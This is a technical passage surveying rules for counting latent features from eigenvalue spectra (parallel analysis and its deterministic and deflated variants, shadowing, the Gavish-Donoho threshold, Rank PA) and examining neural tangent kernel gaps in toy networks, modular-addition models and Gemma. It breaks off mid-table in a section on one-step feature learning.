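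Horn generated his random data by simulation. Most researchers now use a version by Andreas Buja and Nermin Eyuboglu, who shuffled the real data instead:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the data.
2. Shuffle each variable's values across the samples, separately for each variable. Every variable keeps its own values but loses its relation to the others.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled data, and repeat with about 20 shuffles.
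4. Keep the first component if its eigenvalue exceeds a chosen percentile of the largest shuffled eigenvalues. Then compare the second eigenvalue with the second-largest shuffled ones, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

The method had no proof for half a century, until *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2019) gave one. Shuffling leaves independent noise statistically unchanged, but it removes the correlations that a feature creates between neurons. In the five-feature layer, the strongest feature has a variance of 20 along a single direction. After shuffling, that variance is 0.04 in each of the 500 neurons, with no common direction. The largest eigenvalue of the shuffled data is therefore close to that of the noise alone.

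Dobriban's theorem guarantees that, for large datasets with independent samples, parallel analysis keeps every factor whose eigenvalue settles clearly above the noise edge and rejects every factor whose eigenvalue settles clearly below it. The theorem does not cover eigenvalues that settle at the edge, as those of all factors below the detection threshold do. In practice, parallel analysis misses most of these weak factors and occasionally accepts one by chance.

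The theorem also requires each factor to affect many variables. Suppose the feature of strength 20 were stored in a single neuron. Shuffling that neuron's values would not change their variance, so the largest eigenvalue would be about 21.5 both before and after. The first comparison would fail, so the procedure would stop at a count of zero and miss the other features too. A factor does not have to be spread very widely, though. In one of Dobriban's simulations, six variables out of 300 were enough.

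### Why parallel analysis tends to count too many

*Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2019) reviews evidence that parallel analysis did well in simulations where the true number of components was known. In 1986, William Zwick and Wayne Velicer compared five rules on small simulated datasets and found parallel analysis consistently accurate. About 65% of its errors were overestimates. In a 1995 review, Louis Glorfeld judged it the most accurate method available, and again its errors were mostly overestimates.

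The choice of percentile explains part of this. Horn compared each eigenvalue with the average of the simulated ones. In large datasets of pure noise, the largest eigenvalue exceeds its average nearly half the time, so Horn's version would often find a factor where there is none. Requiring the largest eigenvalue to exceed the largest from each of 19 shuffled copies of the data reduces false alarms to one in twenty such datasets.

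Dobriban and Owen's deterministic parallel analysis (DPA) removes the randomness of shuffling. It uses each variable's variance to calculate where the noise edge would be if the variables were unrelated, then keeps the eigenvalues above that edge. It allows variables to have different noise variances, unlike the equal-noise test that kept rejecting Johnstone's speech data. It ran 10 to 15 times faster than shuffling in their timing experiment.

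DPA can still overcount, because the largest noise eigenvalue fluctuates around the edge. It exceeds the edge in about 17% of pure-noise samples, according to the Tracy-Widom law. Dobriban and Owen suggest removing these false positives by requiring a singular value (the square root of an eigenvalue, up to scaling) to be at least 5% above the edge. But this margin could also exclude real features. In the five-feature layer, it would raise the DPA cutoff from 3.07 to 3.38, just above the expected position of the third feature.

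### Shadowing

In the five-feature layer, the DPA cutoff is 3.07, above the true noise edge of 2.91, because the rule treats all of each neuron's variance as noise. The features raise that variance by about 5%, which raises the cutoff by the same proportion. The third eigenvalue (3.33) is above the cutoff but the fourth (2.96) is below it, so DPA counts three features.

Shuffling gives the same count if every eigenvalue has to exceed the largest shuffled one. The usual sequential version compares the fourth eigenvalue with the fourth shuffled one, which averages about 2.91, so it would often accept the fourth feature too. The choice of comparison can therefore change the count when an eigenvalue is near the edge.

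Most of the increase in the cutoff comes from the strongest feature. Dobriban calls this effect shadowing, in which a very strong factor raises the estimated noise level so much that weaker factors fail the test. If the first feature's strength rises from 20 to 100 and the other features stay the same, their expected eigenvalues don't change, but the cutoff rises to 3.53 and the count falls to two. At a strength of 400, the cutoff is 5.28 and the count falls to one.

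Dobriban demonstrated shadowing in simulations with 500 samples, 300 variables and two factors. He kept the weaker factor at a strength that parallel analysis easily detects and strengthened the other. Parallel analysis found both almost without error until the stronger factor's loadings were about four times those of the weaker one. Beyond about six times, or 34 times the variance, it consistently found only one. By his rough calculation, parallel analysis misses a factor when that factor's share of the total signal, measured by loading size, is below about 1/√n + 1/√d. He therefore says that the method selects the *relatively* important factors.

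Giant factors are common. Dobriban and Owen give the examples of stock prices that rise and fall together and of general ability in test scores. At one layer of Pythia-160M, the dominant component accounts for 93.3% of the variance, which would make the average shuffled variance about fifteen times what the remaining components alone would produce.

### Deflation

To counter shadowing, Dobriban and Owen subtract each component that passes from the data, recalculate the edge from what is left, and test the next component. They call this method DDPA, for deflated DPA. In the five-feature layer, the successive cutoffs are 3.07, 2.94, 2.91, 2.89 and 2.88. The fourth eigenvalue, at 2.96, now passes in most samples.

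But the cutoff for a fifth component is 2.88, which is below the true noise edge, and the largest noise eigenvalue averages about 2.89. DDPA therefore accepts a fifth component roughly half the time. When it does, the count of five is correct by luck, because the fifth eigenvector contains almost no information about the fifth feature.

The cutoff falls too far because deflation removes noise along with the features. The four sample eigenvalues add up to 32.5, but the features' true strengths add up to only 25.4, so subtracting the components leaves an average variance of 0.987 per neuron, less than the true noise variance of 1. This fits Dobriban and Owen's simulations, in which DDPA resisted shadowing but slightly overestimated the number of factors, and its count varied more from sample to sample than DPA's.

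### The threshold that gives the best reconstruction

Gavish and Donoho set their cutoff for a different purpose, to reconstruct a low-rank matrix hidden in noise as accurately as possible. Keeping a component that reflects a real feature can still make the reconstruction worse, because its estimated direction and size are noisy.

Gavish and Donoho showed that the best cutoff for the singular values of a square matrix is 4/√3, or about 2.31, in units where the noise edge is 2. They illustrate this with a 100 × 100 matrix containing two real signals. The signals produce singular values of about 2.9 and 2.29, which both lie beyond the edge and stand out in the histogram. The cutoff excludes the second signal because 2.29 is just below 2.31.

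For other shapes, the cutoff depends on the aspect ratio. At γ = 0.5, it is 1.979 for singular values, or 3.91 for eigenvalues. In the five-feature layer, only the first two features exceed the cutoff.

The reason is visible in the reconstruction errors. Leaving out a feature of strength θ adds θ to the squared error per sample. Keeping it, if it is above the detection threshold, adds

1 + γ + 3γ/θ.

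The second feature has strength 3. The loss is 2 if it is kept and 3 if it is dropped, so it is worth keeping. For the third feature, with strength 1.5, dropping it is better because that reduces the loss from 2.5 to 1.5. The two losses are equal at a strength of 2.19, which is about three times the detection threshold and corresponds to an eigenvalue of 3.91.

Keeping all five components, the true number of features, gives a total squared error of 12.7 per sample, almost twice the error of about 6.5 from keeping only two. Gavish and Donoho prove more generally that, for large matrices, their threshold never gives a larger error than keeping the true number of components. Because the threshold is designed to reduce reconstruction error, a researcher who uses it to count features will undercount them.

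When the noise level is unknown, they estimate it from the median singular value. A few very large components barely move the median, so this version largely avoids shadowing. However, it assumes the noise is the same everywhere, which DPA does not.

Dobriban and Owen apply the same standard in a final method, DDPA+. It keeps deflating only while each component improves the reconstruction, and their formula also handles unequal noise. It too should stop at two components in the five-feature layer.

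### Four counts from one genetic dataset

Dobriban and Owen tried their methods on data from the Human Genome Diversity Project, which sampled people around the world to study genetic variation. The dataset covers 1,043 people from 51 populations, with 9,730 genetic markers from chromosome 22. The counts were:

| Method | Components kept |
|---|---|
| Parallel analysis with shuffling | 212 |
| DPA | 122 |
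| DDPA | 1,042 |
| DDPA+ | 4 |

The first two methods use nearly the same null model but different cutoffs. DPA keeps its cutoff at the edge of the bulk, while the shuffling version compares the 200th eigenvalue with the 200th shuffled one, which lies further down in the bulk. This small difference adds 90 components because many eigenvalues lie close together near the cutoff.

DDPA failed because each subtraction lowered the cutoff enough to admit the next component, until nothing was left in the data. Dobriban and Owen attribute this failure to the structure of the sample. People belong to populations within regions and continents, so they are not independent draws from one distribution. The procedure had no natural stopping point because the remaining eigenvalues never came to resemble a Marchenko-Pastur bulk.

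Nobody knows the correct count here. When Dobriban and Owen plotted the components, they found clear clusters of people in at least the first eight and much less structure after that. They therefore consider DDPA+ conservative, and think shuffling and DPA keep many more components than can be estimated well from the data, even if that many factors exist.

### Extreme values and mixed strengths

The noise edge also depends on extreme values being rare. In a layer of 500 neurons with 1,000 inputs, a single value about 27 standard deviations from its mean is enough to create an outlier eigenvalue. Shuffling only moves that value to another input, so the shuffled data have an outlier eigenvalue too. This prevents parallel analysis from counting the extreme value as a feature, but it also raises the cutoff for real features.

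*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (Jha, 2026) describes Rank PA, a method that replaces each value with its rank within its variable before shuffling. The largest value in a variable is then only about 1.7 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it was originally. Jha tests the method on simulated data with 2,000 samples and up to 400 variables.

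Ordinary parallel analysis, DPA and Rank PA all found the correct number of factors every time in a test with 12 equally weak factors, 400 variables and normally distributed noise. Jha then drew the noise from a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which produces more extreme values. Rank PA was still right every time, but ordinary parallel analysis and DPA were always wrong. When the factors were much stronger, ordinary parallel analysis worked with the same heavy-tailed noise, but DPA did not.

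When strong and weak factors were mixed, ordinary parallel analysis never found the correct number, even with normal noise. Jha attributes this to shadowing and expects the newer variants to share the weakness, but DPA was right in at least 99% of the normal-noise runs with 12 factors and in about 80% or more with 24. This is surprising because the two methods estimate nearly the same edge. Some of the difference may come from how the simulations implemented them. With heavy-tailed noise, DPA failed on the mixed factors as well.

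Rank PA can also fail. In one of the two kinds of model that Jha simulated, it always chose the wrong number of factors when there were 24 of mixed strength, whatever the noise. Jha's theorem that Rank PA finds the correct number of factors as the data grow cannot hold in general, because it sets no minimum strength for the factors. With Gaussian noise, no test can reliably detect a dense direction below the detection threshold, and converting the data to ranks adds no information.

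The rules agree on some real datasets but not others. For a classic set of nine mental ability tests, Rank PA, ordinary parallel analysis, DPA and four other estimates all gave three factors. For 116 monthly series on the US economy since 1959, Rank PA and ordinary parallel analysis gave seven, and another method gave five. DPA gave 50 and three information criteria gave 20, but these were the maximum counts Jha allowed, so they show only that these rules gave no number below their limits.

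### What each rule counts

The rules can give different numbers of components, partly because of error and partly because they are designed for different purposes. The table shows their results for the five-feature layer at two sample sizes, calculated from the limiting formulas.

| Rule | What it keeps | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser | Components with more variance than an average neuron | About 204 | About 205 |
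| Largest gap or ratio | Components before the biggest drop | 1 | 1 |
| Gavish and Donoho | Components that improve the reconstruction | 2 | 3 |
| DPA, or shuffling with the largest shuffled value | Components larger than unrelated neurons would produce | 3 | 5 |
| DDPA | The same, after removing stronger components | 4 or slightly more | 5 or a few more |
| Known noise edge | Components larger than the noise would produce | 4 in most samples | 5 |

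Gavish and Donoho's threshold selects two components, which is the right number to keep for reconstruction. DPA selects three, a cautious count of the components that can be detected. Neither rule estimates the number of features in the layer, which is five at both sample sizes.

With 10,000 inputs, the known noise edge and DPA both give the correct count of five, even though there is no visible gap after the fifth eigenvalue. That eigenvalue is about 1.65 and the noise edge is 1.50, so the drop is only about 0.15, smaller than each of the four drops before it. A clear gap can also give the wrong count, since the largest drop comes after the first eigenvalue at both sample sizes.

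The largest gap works well when all the features have similar strengths and are far above the noise. If all five features had a strength of 20, their eigenvalues would cluster around 21.5, and with 1,000 inputs the largest gap, DPA, and Gavish and Donoho's threshold would all give five. If a sixth feature of strength 0.5 were added, all three would still give five.

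## Do gaps in trained networks' kernels match known features?

The five-feature layer is an invented example, so we know its true count. To test whether a gap gives the right count in a trained network, researchers need networks whose features they already know. Lin's study of the empirical neural tangent kernel is the fullest such test, and its claims changed between versions. In October 2025, Lin reported sharp drops in the spectra of two small networks and matched them to known features. The May 2026 version omits one of those networks and adds a transformer and a language model. In its abstract, Lin claims that the top eigenvectors align with features and no longer mentions gaps.

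### One kernel, several matrices

For a network with C outputs, the kernel compares every pair of outputs as well as every pair of inputs:

K_ij(x, x′) = Σ_μ (∂fᵢ(x)/∂θ_μ)(∂fⱼ(x′)/∂θ_μ).

With N inputs and C outputs, the kernel is an N × N × C × C array, which a researcher has to turn into a square matrix before computing eigenvalues. The per-class form keeps one output at a time (i = j) and gives C matrices of size N × N, which Lin sometimes averages. The flattened form arranges the whole array as one NC × NC matrix. The layerwise form restricts the sum to the parameters of one layer. The layerwise kernels add up to the full kernel, so a layer with large gradients can hide the structure of the others there.

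The number of large eigenvalues depends on the form of the kernel. Suppose five outputs have identical per-class matrices, each with three large eigenvalues, and the kernel entries between different outputs are zero. The flattened matrix then has fifteen large eigenvalues.

Lin's reason for looking at this kernel comes from the theory of very wide networks. In that theory the kernel barely changes during training, and the trained network computes

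f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y,

where X is the training inputs and y their labels. Ordinary networks do change their kernels, and some researchers conjecture that the formula still works if they measure the kernel after training. Lin notes that the experiments fall outside the conditions of the proof and treats the theory only as motivation.

### Fifty features and fifty outputs

The network that Lin later left out is the toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues. It takes 50 numbers, compresses them into m hidden neurons and tries to reproduce all 50:

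f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each of the 50 numbers is a feature, and the training loss gives each one 0.8 times the weight of the one before. Lin computed the flattened kernel, a matrix with 25,000 rows, on 500 data points for hidden widths of 10 and 40 and for inputs with different shares of zeros. The kernel's spectrum has two drops, one near the number of features the network can reconstruct and one at 50 in every setting.

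The second drop comes at 50, the number of features in the data, even in settings where the network cannot have learned all 50. The fiftieth feature counts about 1/56,000 as much in the loss as the first. When the inputs are dense, meaning seldom zero, a network of this kind stores roughly one feature per hidden neuron, so a width of 10 leaves about 40 features unlearned.

Fifty is also the number of outputs, and there is good reason to think this determines where the drop occurs. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, studied wide networks with random weights. They showed that the largest eigenvalues of a matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues as the kernel belong to one direction per output, which is the average gradient of that output over the inputs. In their simulations with ten outputs, the ten largest eigenvalues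 formed a separate group even though the networks were untrained.

The toy model is neither wide nor random, but the same mechanism works in an idealised version of it. Let all 50 inputs vary evenly between 0 and 1, and let ten hidden neurons each copy one feature. For the other 40 features the network always outputs the average, 0.5. The gradient of output i with respect to W is then

wᵢxᵀ + (Wx)eᵢᵀ,

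where wᵢ is the ith column of W and eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. For an ignored feature wᵢ is zero, but the second term remains, because the hidden neurons are active and training could still connect them to that output. Working out the eigenvalues of the flattened kernel, divided by the number of data points, gives ten values of about 15 or more, 39 of about 2.7, one of about 1.4, and nothing above 0.34.

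This network has learned ten features, and its spectrum drops after the 10th eigenvalue and again after the 50th, as in Lin's experiment. The 40 eigenvalues between the drops come from outputs whose features the network does not use.

Lin also found that the top eigenvectors line up with the individual features, which a count of outputs alone would not show. To get this match, Lin had to rescale the gradients by a power of each feature's importance, and tried several powers. A researcher examining an unfamiliar network would not know these importances. Every feature in this model also has its own output, so an eigenvector that follows one output will often resemble the matching feature.

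The same ambiguity affects an older result about the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) trained small classifiers on data drawn from k clusters, where k was 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50, and found k eigenvalues above the gap each time. But each cluster was its own class with its own output, so the number of eigenvalues could have matched k because of the clusters or because of the outputs. The number can also depend on how the outputs become probabilities. Under a simplified model of the gradients, *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (2024) derives K − 1 outlier eigenvalues for K classes, because K probabilities that sum to one have only K − 1 degrees of freedom.

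### How to separate features from outputs

A small change to Lin's data would distinguish the two explanations. The data could be generated from only 25 independent features, each copied into two of the 50 input positions, while the network keeps its 50 outputs. If the drop then moves to 25, its position reflects the number of features. The calculation for the idealised network suggests it will instead stay at 50, which would mean its position reflects the number of outputs.

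The reverse experiment keeps 50 features and gives the network 100 outputs, two for each feature. This requires separate output weights, because the original model uses W for both compression and reconstruction. If the position of the eigenvalue gap reflects the number of outputs rather than the number of features, the gap would move to 100.

A third test, which needs no retraining, is to subtract from each output its average over the data, as Karakida and colleagues do. This removes the average gradients and, with them, the C large eigenvalues. If the drop at 50 also disappears, the average gradients caused it. Running all three tests on an untrained copy as well would show how much of the result depends on learning.

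### Two blocks of 56

Lin's other small network adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 29, which means finding the remainder when a + b is divided by 29. Each of the 29² = 841 possible inputs is a pair (a, b), coded as two lists of 29 entries with a single 1 in each. The network multiplies this input by a weight matrix, squares the result in each of 512 hidden neurons, and applies a second weight matrix to produce 29 outputs.

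Researchers know that such a network solves the problem by representing the numbers as waves, called Fourier features, such as cos(2πka/29) and sin(2πka/29). There are 14 distinct frequencies k, each with a cosine and a sine, so a single variable has 28 waves.

Lin found two blocks of 56 similar eigenvalues, each ending in a sharp drop. The upper one, the input block, matches waves in a and waves in b. The lower one, the sum-and-difference block, matches waves in a + b and waves in a − b. Lin scored each match by adding up the squared inner products between a block's 56 eigenvectors and a family of 28 waves, so a perfect score is 28.

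| Block | Waves in a and b | Waves in a + b and a − b | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 27.54 | 0.13 | 1.83 |
| Sum-and-difference | 0.27 | 26.53 | 1.80 |

The control scores match what we would expect by chance. A random 56-dimensional subspace of an 841-dimensional space captures 56/841 of any function on average, so the expected total for 28 functions is 1.86.

The matches are close, but 56 is the dimension of a space of functions, and the waves are only one basis for that space. A function of a has 29 values, and requiring them to average zero leaves 28 degrees of freedom. The same holds for b. The functions of the form g(a) + h(b), with g and h each averaging zero, therefore form a space of 2(p − 1) = 56 dimensions when p = 29. Another basis, built from indicators such as "a is 7", would receive exactly the same score. The block shows that the kernel treats a and b as separate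 variables, which would also be true of a network that had memorised a table.

Lin matched individual eigenvectors to individual waves only after rotating them. The 56 eigenvalues are almost equal, so the eigenvectors within the block are arbitrary. Lin's procedure selects the functions in the block that change most smoothly as a or b increases by one, counting 28 and 0 as neighbours. Within the space of all functions of a, these are always the Fourier waves, so the rotation would have produced waves from this space whether or not the network used them.

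### Why the input block exists before training

The input block was already present in the randomly initialised network. Lin explains this with the formula for the first layer's kernel. For output i it is

K(x, x′) = 4 (x · x′) Σₖ Vₖᵢ² (Wx)ₖ(Wx′)ₖ,

where W holds the first layer's weights, V the second's, and k runs over the hidden neurons. Let s be the number of positions in which two pairs agree: 2 for the same pair, 1 if they share only a or only b, and 0 otherwise. The factor x · x′ equals s. With independent random weights, the sum over many neurons is also roughly proportional to s. The untrained kernel is then proportional to s², so its entries are 4, 1 or 0 up to a common scale.

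Its eigenvalues follow from a short calculation:

1. For a constant function, add up one row of the matrix. The pair itself contributes 4, and the 28 pairs sharing a and the 28 sharing b contribute 1 each, for an eigenvalue of 60.
2. For a function g(a) that averages zero, the pair itself contributes 4g(a) and the pairs sharing a contribute 28g(a). The pairs sharing b contribute −g(a), because the values of g sum to zero. The eigenvalue is 31.
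3. The same argument gives 31 for functions of b, so this eigenvalue appears 56 times.
4. For the remaining 784 dimensions, the values sum to zero along every row and column of the grid of pairs. The eigenvalue is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2.

In this approximation, an untrained network has one eigenvalue of 60 and 56 eigenvalues of 31. The next is 2, a drop by a factor of more than fifteen. A finite number of hidden neurons blurs these values, but the gap is far too large to vanish with 512 neurons.

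Lin suggests that the block might have allowed a researcher to predict, before training, that the network would use Fourier features. This is doubtful because the calculation doesn't use the labels, so a network about to learn multiplication, or a table of random answers, would start with the same 56 eigenvalues. The block reflects how the inputs are coded. Lin makes part of this point, noting that the kernel inherits information from the architecture and the dataset.

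Other untrained networks have groups of eigenvalues with predictable sizes. *Approximate Spectral Decomposition of Fisher Information Matrix for Simple ReLU Networks* (2021) analyses a shallow network with random hidden weights. The top eigenvalue is followed by a group of d eigenvalues and a group of (d − 1)(d + 2)/2, where d is the number of inputs. For ten inputs, the groups have 10 and 54 eigenvalues. They come from the symmetry of the weights, not from anything the network has learned.

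### The block that appears with generalisation

The sum-and-difference block is better evidence of learning. The network first answers all the training pairs correctly but fails on nearly all the others. Around epoch 90 in Lin's main run, its accuracy on unseen pairs quickly rises to 100%, a delayed improvement called grokking. The eigenvalues of the sum-and-difference block jump at about the same time and create the second drop. Lin found the same sequence with moduli of 19, 23 and 31, where the blocks have 36, 44 and 60 members.

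A network that had only memorised its training pairs did not show this drop, so neither the input coding nor training alone explains it. The match is also specific. Apart from the constant, functions on the 841 pairs divide into 30 groups of 28, one containing functions of b and the others containing functions of a + mb for each m from 0 to 28. Addition corresponds to the group with m = 1, and the block consists almost entirely of that group and one other.

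Squaring explains the other. A hidden neuron that adds a wave in a to a wave in b, and then squares the total, produces the product

2 cos(ωa) cos(ωb) = cos(ω(a + b)) + cos(ω(a − b)).

Every such neuron creates both sum waves and difference waves. In Andrey Gromov's solution for this architecture, the output weights cancel the difference waves because the correct answer depends only on the sum. Half of the block's 56 dimensions therefore hold functions that the hidden layer computes but the output doesn't use. A researcher could report the features as 56 functions, 28 frequencies counted across both variables, two variables, or the one variable that determines the answer. The gap matches the first description but doesn't establish which one is right.

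The drop and the alignment also develop differently. In the October version, Lin observed the eigenvectors turning towards the sum and difference waves both well before grokking and after it, with nothing special at the transition. In the May version, Lin reports that the alignment improves fastest near the onset of grokking. These observations are compatible because a gradual change can be faster at some times than at others. But a researcher who waited for the gap would have missed the feature's early stages.

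### A transformer with two key frequencies

The transformer in the May version learns the same addition problem differently. It uses only a few of the 14 frequencies, and which ones it uses depends on the random seed. In the run Lin describes in most detail, a Fourier analysis of the embedding matrix, which turns input symbols into vectors, shows two key frequencies, 1 and 12.

Lin examined the layerwise kernels because gradients in different layers of this model differ in size by orders of magnitude. In each of four parameter groups, the eigenvalues drop after the fifth. The expected features are four waves, a sine and a cosine at each of two frequencies, and Lin suggests that the fifth direction is a constant or something similar. The top five directions score between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4 against the expected waves, while the random controls score at most 0.16.

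This is stronger evidence for Fourier features than the input block provides. All 14 frequencies are equivalent under the symmetry of the inputs, so that symmetry cannot explain why the kernel favours the two that this network uses.

For the last layer, however, the test is less novel. The output there is a weight matrix times the final activation vector r(x), and Lin shows that the layer's kernel is r(x) · r(x′) for each output. The kernel's eigenvectors are those of a PCA on the final activations without subtracting their average, and a gap in the kernel's spectrum is a gap in the activations' spectrum. Leaving the average in place is also a natural explanation for the constant direction.

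The gap was not reliable. Lin trained four more transformers from different seeds for 4,000 epochs, and sharp gaps did not appear consistently:

| Run | Key frequencies | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Score for the MLP's input weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 96.9% | 7.34 of 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 67.0% | 5.45 of 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 100% | 3.82 of 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 91.9% | 4.63 of 6 |

The MLP is the block of ordinary neurons that follows the attention heads. The top directions still overlap strongly with the right waves, far above the controls' overlap of about 0.1 to 0.2. Lin speculates that the networks had not finished converging and leaves open when sharp gaps emerge.

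These runs show that the top of the spectrum can contain the right features even when there is no gap below them, whereas the October results had linked the features to a gap. But Lin used the number of key frequencies, which came from the embedding matrix, to decide how many directions to take. Without that number or a visible gap, a researcher would not have known how many to take.

### A language model without a count

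Nobody has a list of the true features of Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google, so Lin tested whether kernel eigenvectors could pick out grammatical labels, such as noun or past tense, in passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The test used a fixed number of directions per layer, 25, which was not determined by a gap, so the experiment doesn't measure how many features Gemma has.

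Lin compared the kernel's directions with the same number of principal components of the activations. The score was the probability that a direction ranks a random passage with the label above a random passage without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In three repetitions with different samples of text, the best kernel direction scored higher than the best principal component in 36 of 41 comparisons, and its average lead over all 41 was about 0.03. For nouns, the kernel scored between 0.96 and 0.97 and the principal components between 0.90 and 0.93. The principal components scored higher in the other five comparisons, three in one sample and two in another, including punctuation both times.

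Choosing the best of many directions inflates all of these scores. With 25 directions in each of Gemma's 18 layers, there are 450 candidates. For a label with 30 positive examples, the minimum Lin allowed, the best of 450 unrelated directions would score about 0.66 by chance. Most of the reported scores are well above that, and the comparison with principal components is fair because both methods used the same number of directions. Still, a modest advantage at finding known labels falls far short of identifying all the model's own features. Lin acknowledges that the checks require known features, and that no one has yet worked out how to interpret the eigenvectors of realistic models without them.

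### What the controls rule out

A random-subspace control tests whether a match comes from dimension alone. Large subspaces overlap with any function, so 420 random directions in the 841-dimensional space would capture about half of it. Lin's blocks score about fifteen times the random level, so their size does not explain the match. The input block also passes this control easily, even though it does not come from training, because the architecture's built-in bias toward certain functions is not random either.

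An untrained-network control guards against mistaking structure that comes from the architecture, the input coding or the choice of data for learned structure. The input block's gap would be there without training, so it is not evidence of learning, but the sum-and-difference block still is. The trained network still uses the functions in the input block, because it needs a and b to add them.

*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta, 2026) compares predictions from a network's trained and untrained kernels. The network uses a material's chemical composition to estimate the temperature at which it becomes superconducting, with an average error of 2.11 kelvin. Regression has an average error of 2.24 kelvin with the trained kernel and 21.7 kelvin with the untrained one. The trained kernel's error is close to the network's,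 which supports the conjecture behind Lin's work, at least for this network. The untrained result is harder to interpret because that regression may have been poorly tuned. The average temperature is 17.5 kelvin, so always predicting zero would give a smaller error, about 17.5 kelvin.

Kaplan and colleagues also infer features from the trained kernel's spectrum, where fewer than ten eigenvalues lie between a million and a billion. They describe about two of these as principal. Once the kernel is centred, two dimensions hold 92% of the variance and three hold 95.3%. The difference in prediction error cannot validate any of these counts. Validating them requires comparing the trained kernel's spectrum with the untrained kernel's, because a wide random network with a single output already has one very large eigenvalue.

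Neither control can show whether the 50 in the toy model of superposition is the number of features or the number of outputs. A random subspace would not match the features, and training may well change the eigenvectors, but both could be true even if 50 is the number of outputs. Only an experiment that varies the number of features and the number of outputs separately can distinguish the two.

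## How many outliers does training add to a spectrum?

In control experiments, Lin compared a trained kernel with an untrained one. For simple networks, mathematicians have calculated both spectra and found what determines how many eigenvalues training moves out of the bulk.

### The spectrum of an untrained network

The conjugate kernel of two inputs is the inner product of their activations in the last hidden layer. In *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, Fan and Wang calculated its spectrum for networks with random weights, in the limit where the number of inputs n and the number of neurons N in each layer grow in proportion.

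The neurons of a random layer have independent weights, so each neuron acts as an independent sample and the n inputs act as the variables. The aspect ratio is therefore n/N. If the activations for different inputs were uncorrelated, the kernel would follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. But similar inputs produce similar activations. Fan and Wang scale the activation function so that its output has mean 0 and variance 1 for standard Gaussian input, and they write b for its average slope. The true covariance between inputs is then about

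(1 − b²) I + b² G,

where G is the table of inner products between the inputs. Having a finite number of neurons spreads the eigenvalues of this matrix, as a finite sample does, and the next layer repeats the process with the new kernel in place of G. The plain Marchenko-Pastur law returns when b = 0, which happens if the activation function treats positive and negative values alike.

The eigenvalues can vary much more than the plain law predicts. In each layer, their variance is b⁴ times that of the layer before, plus n/N. One of Fan and Wang's simulations passed 3,000 Gaussian inputs with 1,000 dimensions through five layers of 6,000 neurons, using an arctangent activation for which b² is about 0.96. The plain law predicts a variance of 0.5, but the formula gives about 4 by the fifth layer. A researcher who used the plain law's edge of 2.91 as the noise baseline would count several hundred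 outliers in an untrained network.

The tangent kernel of a random network has the same limiting spectrum as a weighted sum of all the layers' conjugate kernels plus a multiple of the identity matrix. The identity term keeps the tangent kernel's smallest eigenvalues away from zero.

These results describe only the bulk, and an untrained network can also have outliers, some of which come from the data. Photographs have a few strong principal components, so Fan and Wang removed the ten strongest from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, before comparing the measured spectra with theory. When they left those components in, the conjugate kernel's spectrum still matched the prediction, but the tangent kernel's did not.

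Other outliers come from the activation function, as Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues note in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022). If the function has a squared part, it adds a positive amount to the kernel entry for every pair of inputs. This amount is proportional to 1/d on average, where d is the input dimension. Over n inputs, these amounts add up to an eigenvalue proportional to n/d. Its eigenvector is nearly constant across the inputs, so it contains no information about the labels.

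Fan and Wang also trained a three-layer network on 1,000 inputs whose labels depended on a single direction. The bulk stretched and large outliers appeared in both kernels. The top two eigenvectors of the conjugate kernel accounted for 96% of the variance in the labels. These outliers are clearly connected to the task, but two eigenvectors were informative even though the target had only one direction and one output.

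### What the first gradient step adds

Ba and colleagues trace such outliers to the first step of gradient descent. They study a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x),

with random weights and Gaussian inputs in d dimensions. The step changes only the first-layer weights wᵢ, and it has a simple form:

1. The update to neuron i is an average over the training inputs. Each input xⱼ contributes itself, multiplied by the prediction error, the output weight aᵢ and the slope σ′(wᵢ · xⱼ).
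2. The network's output is close to zero at the start, so the prediction error is almost equal to the label yⱼ.
3. The slope is its average, μ₁, plus a remainder that varies from neuron to neuron and input to input.
4. The average slope moves neuron i by an amount proportional to μ₁aᵢβ, where β = (1/n) Σ yⱼxⱼ. All the neurons therefore move along the same line, though by different amounts.
5. The remainders mostly cancel. Their total is smaller than the whole update by a factor of about √n, apart from logarithms.

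*How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023) splits the gradient in the same way. An update that moves every neuron's weights along one line has rank one, so the gradient step adds a single spike to the weight matrix.

One gradient step adds at most one outlier, even if the target depends on several directions. If the label is the sum of five functions, each depending on its own direction, the vector β is a single weighted mixture of those directions, so the weights gain at most one outlier. *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (Moniri, Lee et al., 2023) cites a proof that one step can learn only a single direction of such a target when the sample size is proportional to d.

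### Size and direction

Let η be the step size and τ = μ₁η‖β‖ the size of the update. Ba and colleagues prove that the weight matrix gains an outlier only if

τ > (N/d)^(1/4),

which is a form of the detection threshold. With as many neurons as input dimensions, the threshold is 1. The outlier's singular value is then (1 + τ²)/τ, and the bulk ends at 2.

A larger step, an activation function with a steeper average slope, or a longer β gives a larger outlier. The squared length of β is the squared strength of the label's linear part plus the label's variance times d/n. The second term comes from chance correlations between labels and inputs and shrinks as the sample grows, so a smaller sample produces a larger outlier that points less accurately at the target.

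The table applies these formulas to a network with N = d, a tanh activation, a step size of 3 and labels with mean 0 and variance 1. The even label depends on the target direction only through its absolute value.

| Label | Inputs per dimension | Outlier | Squared overlap with the target direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2.96 | 0.42 |
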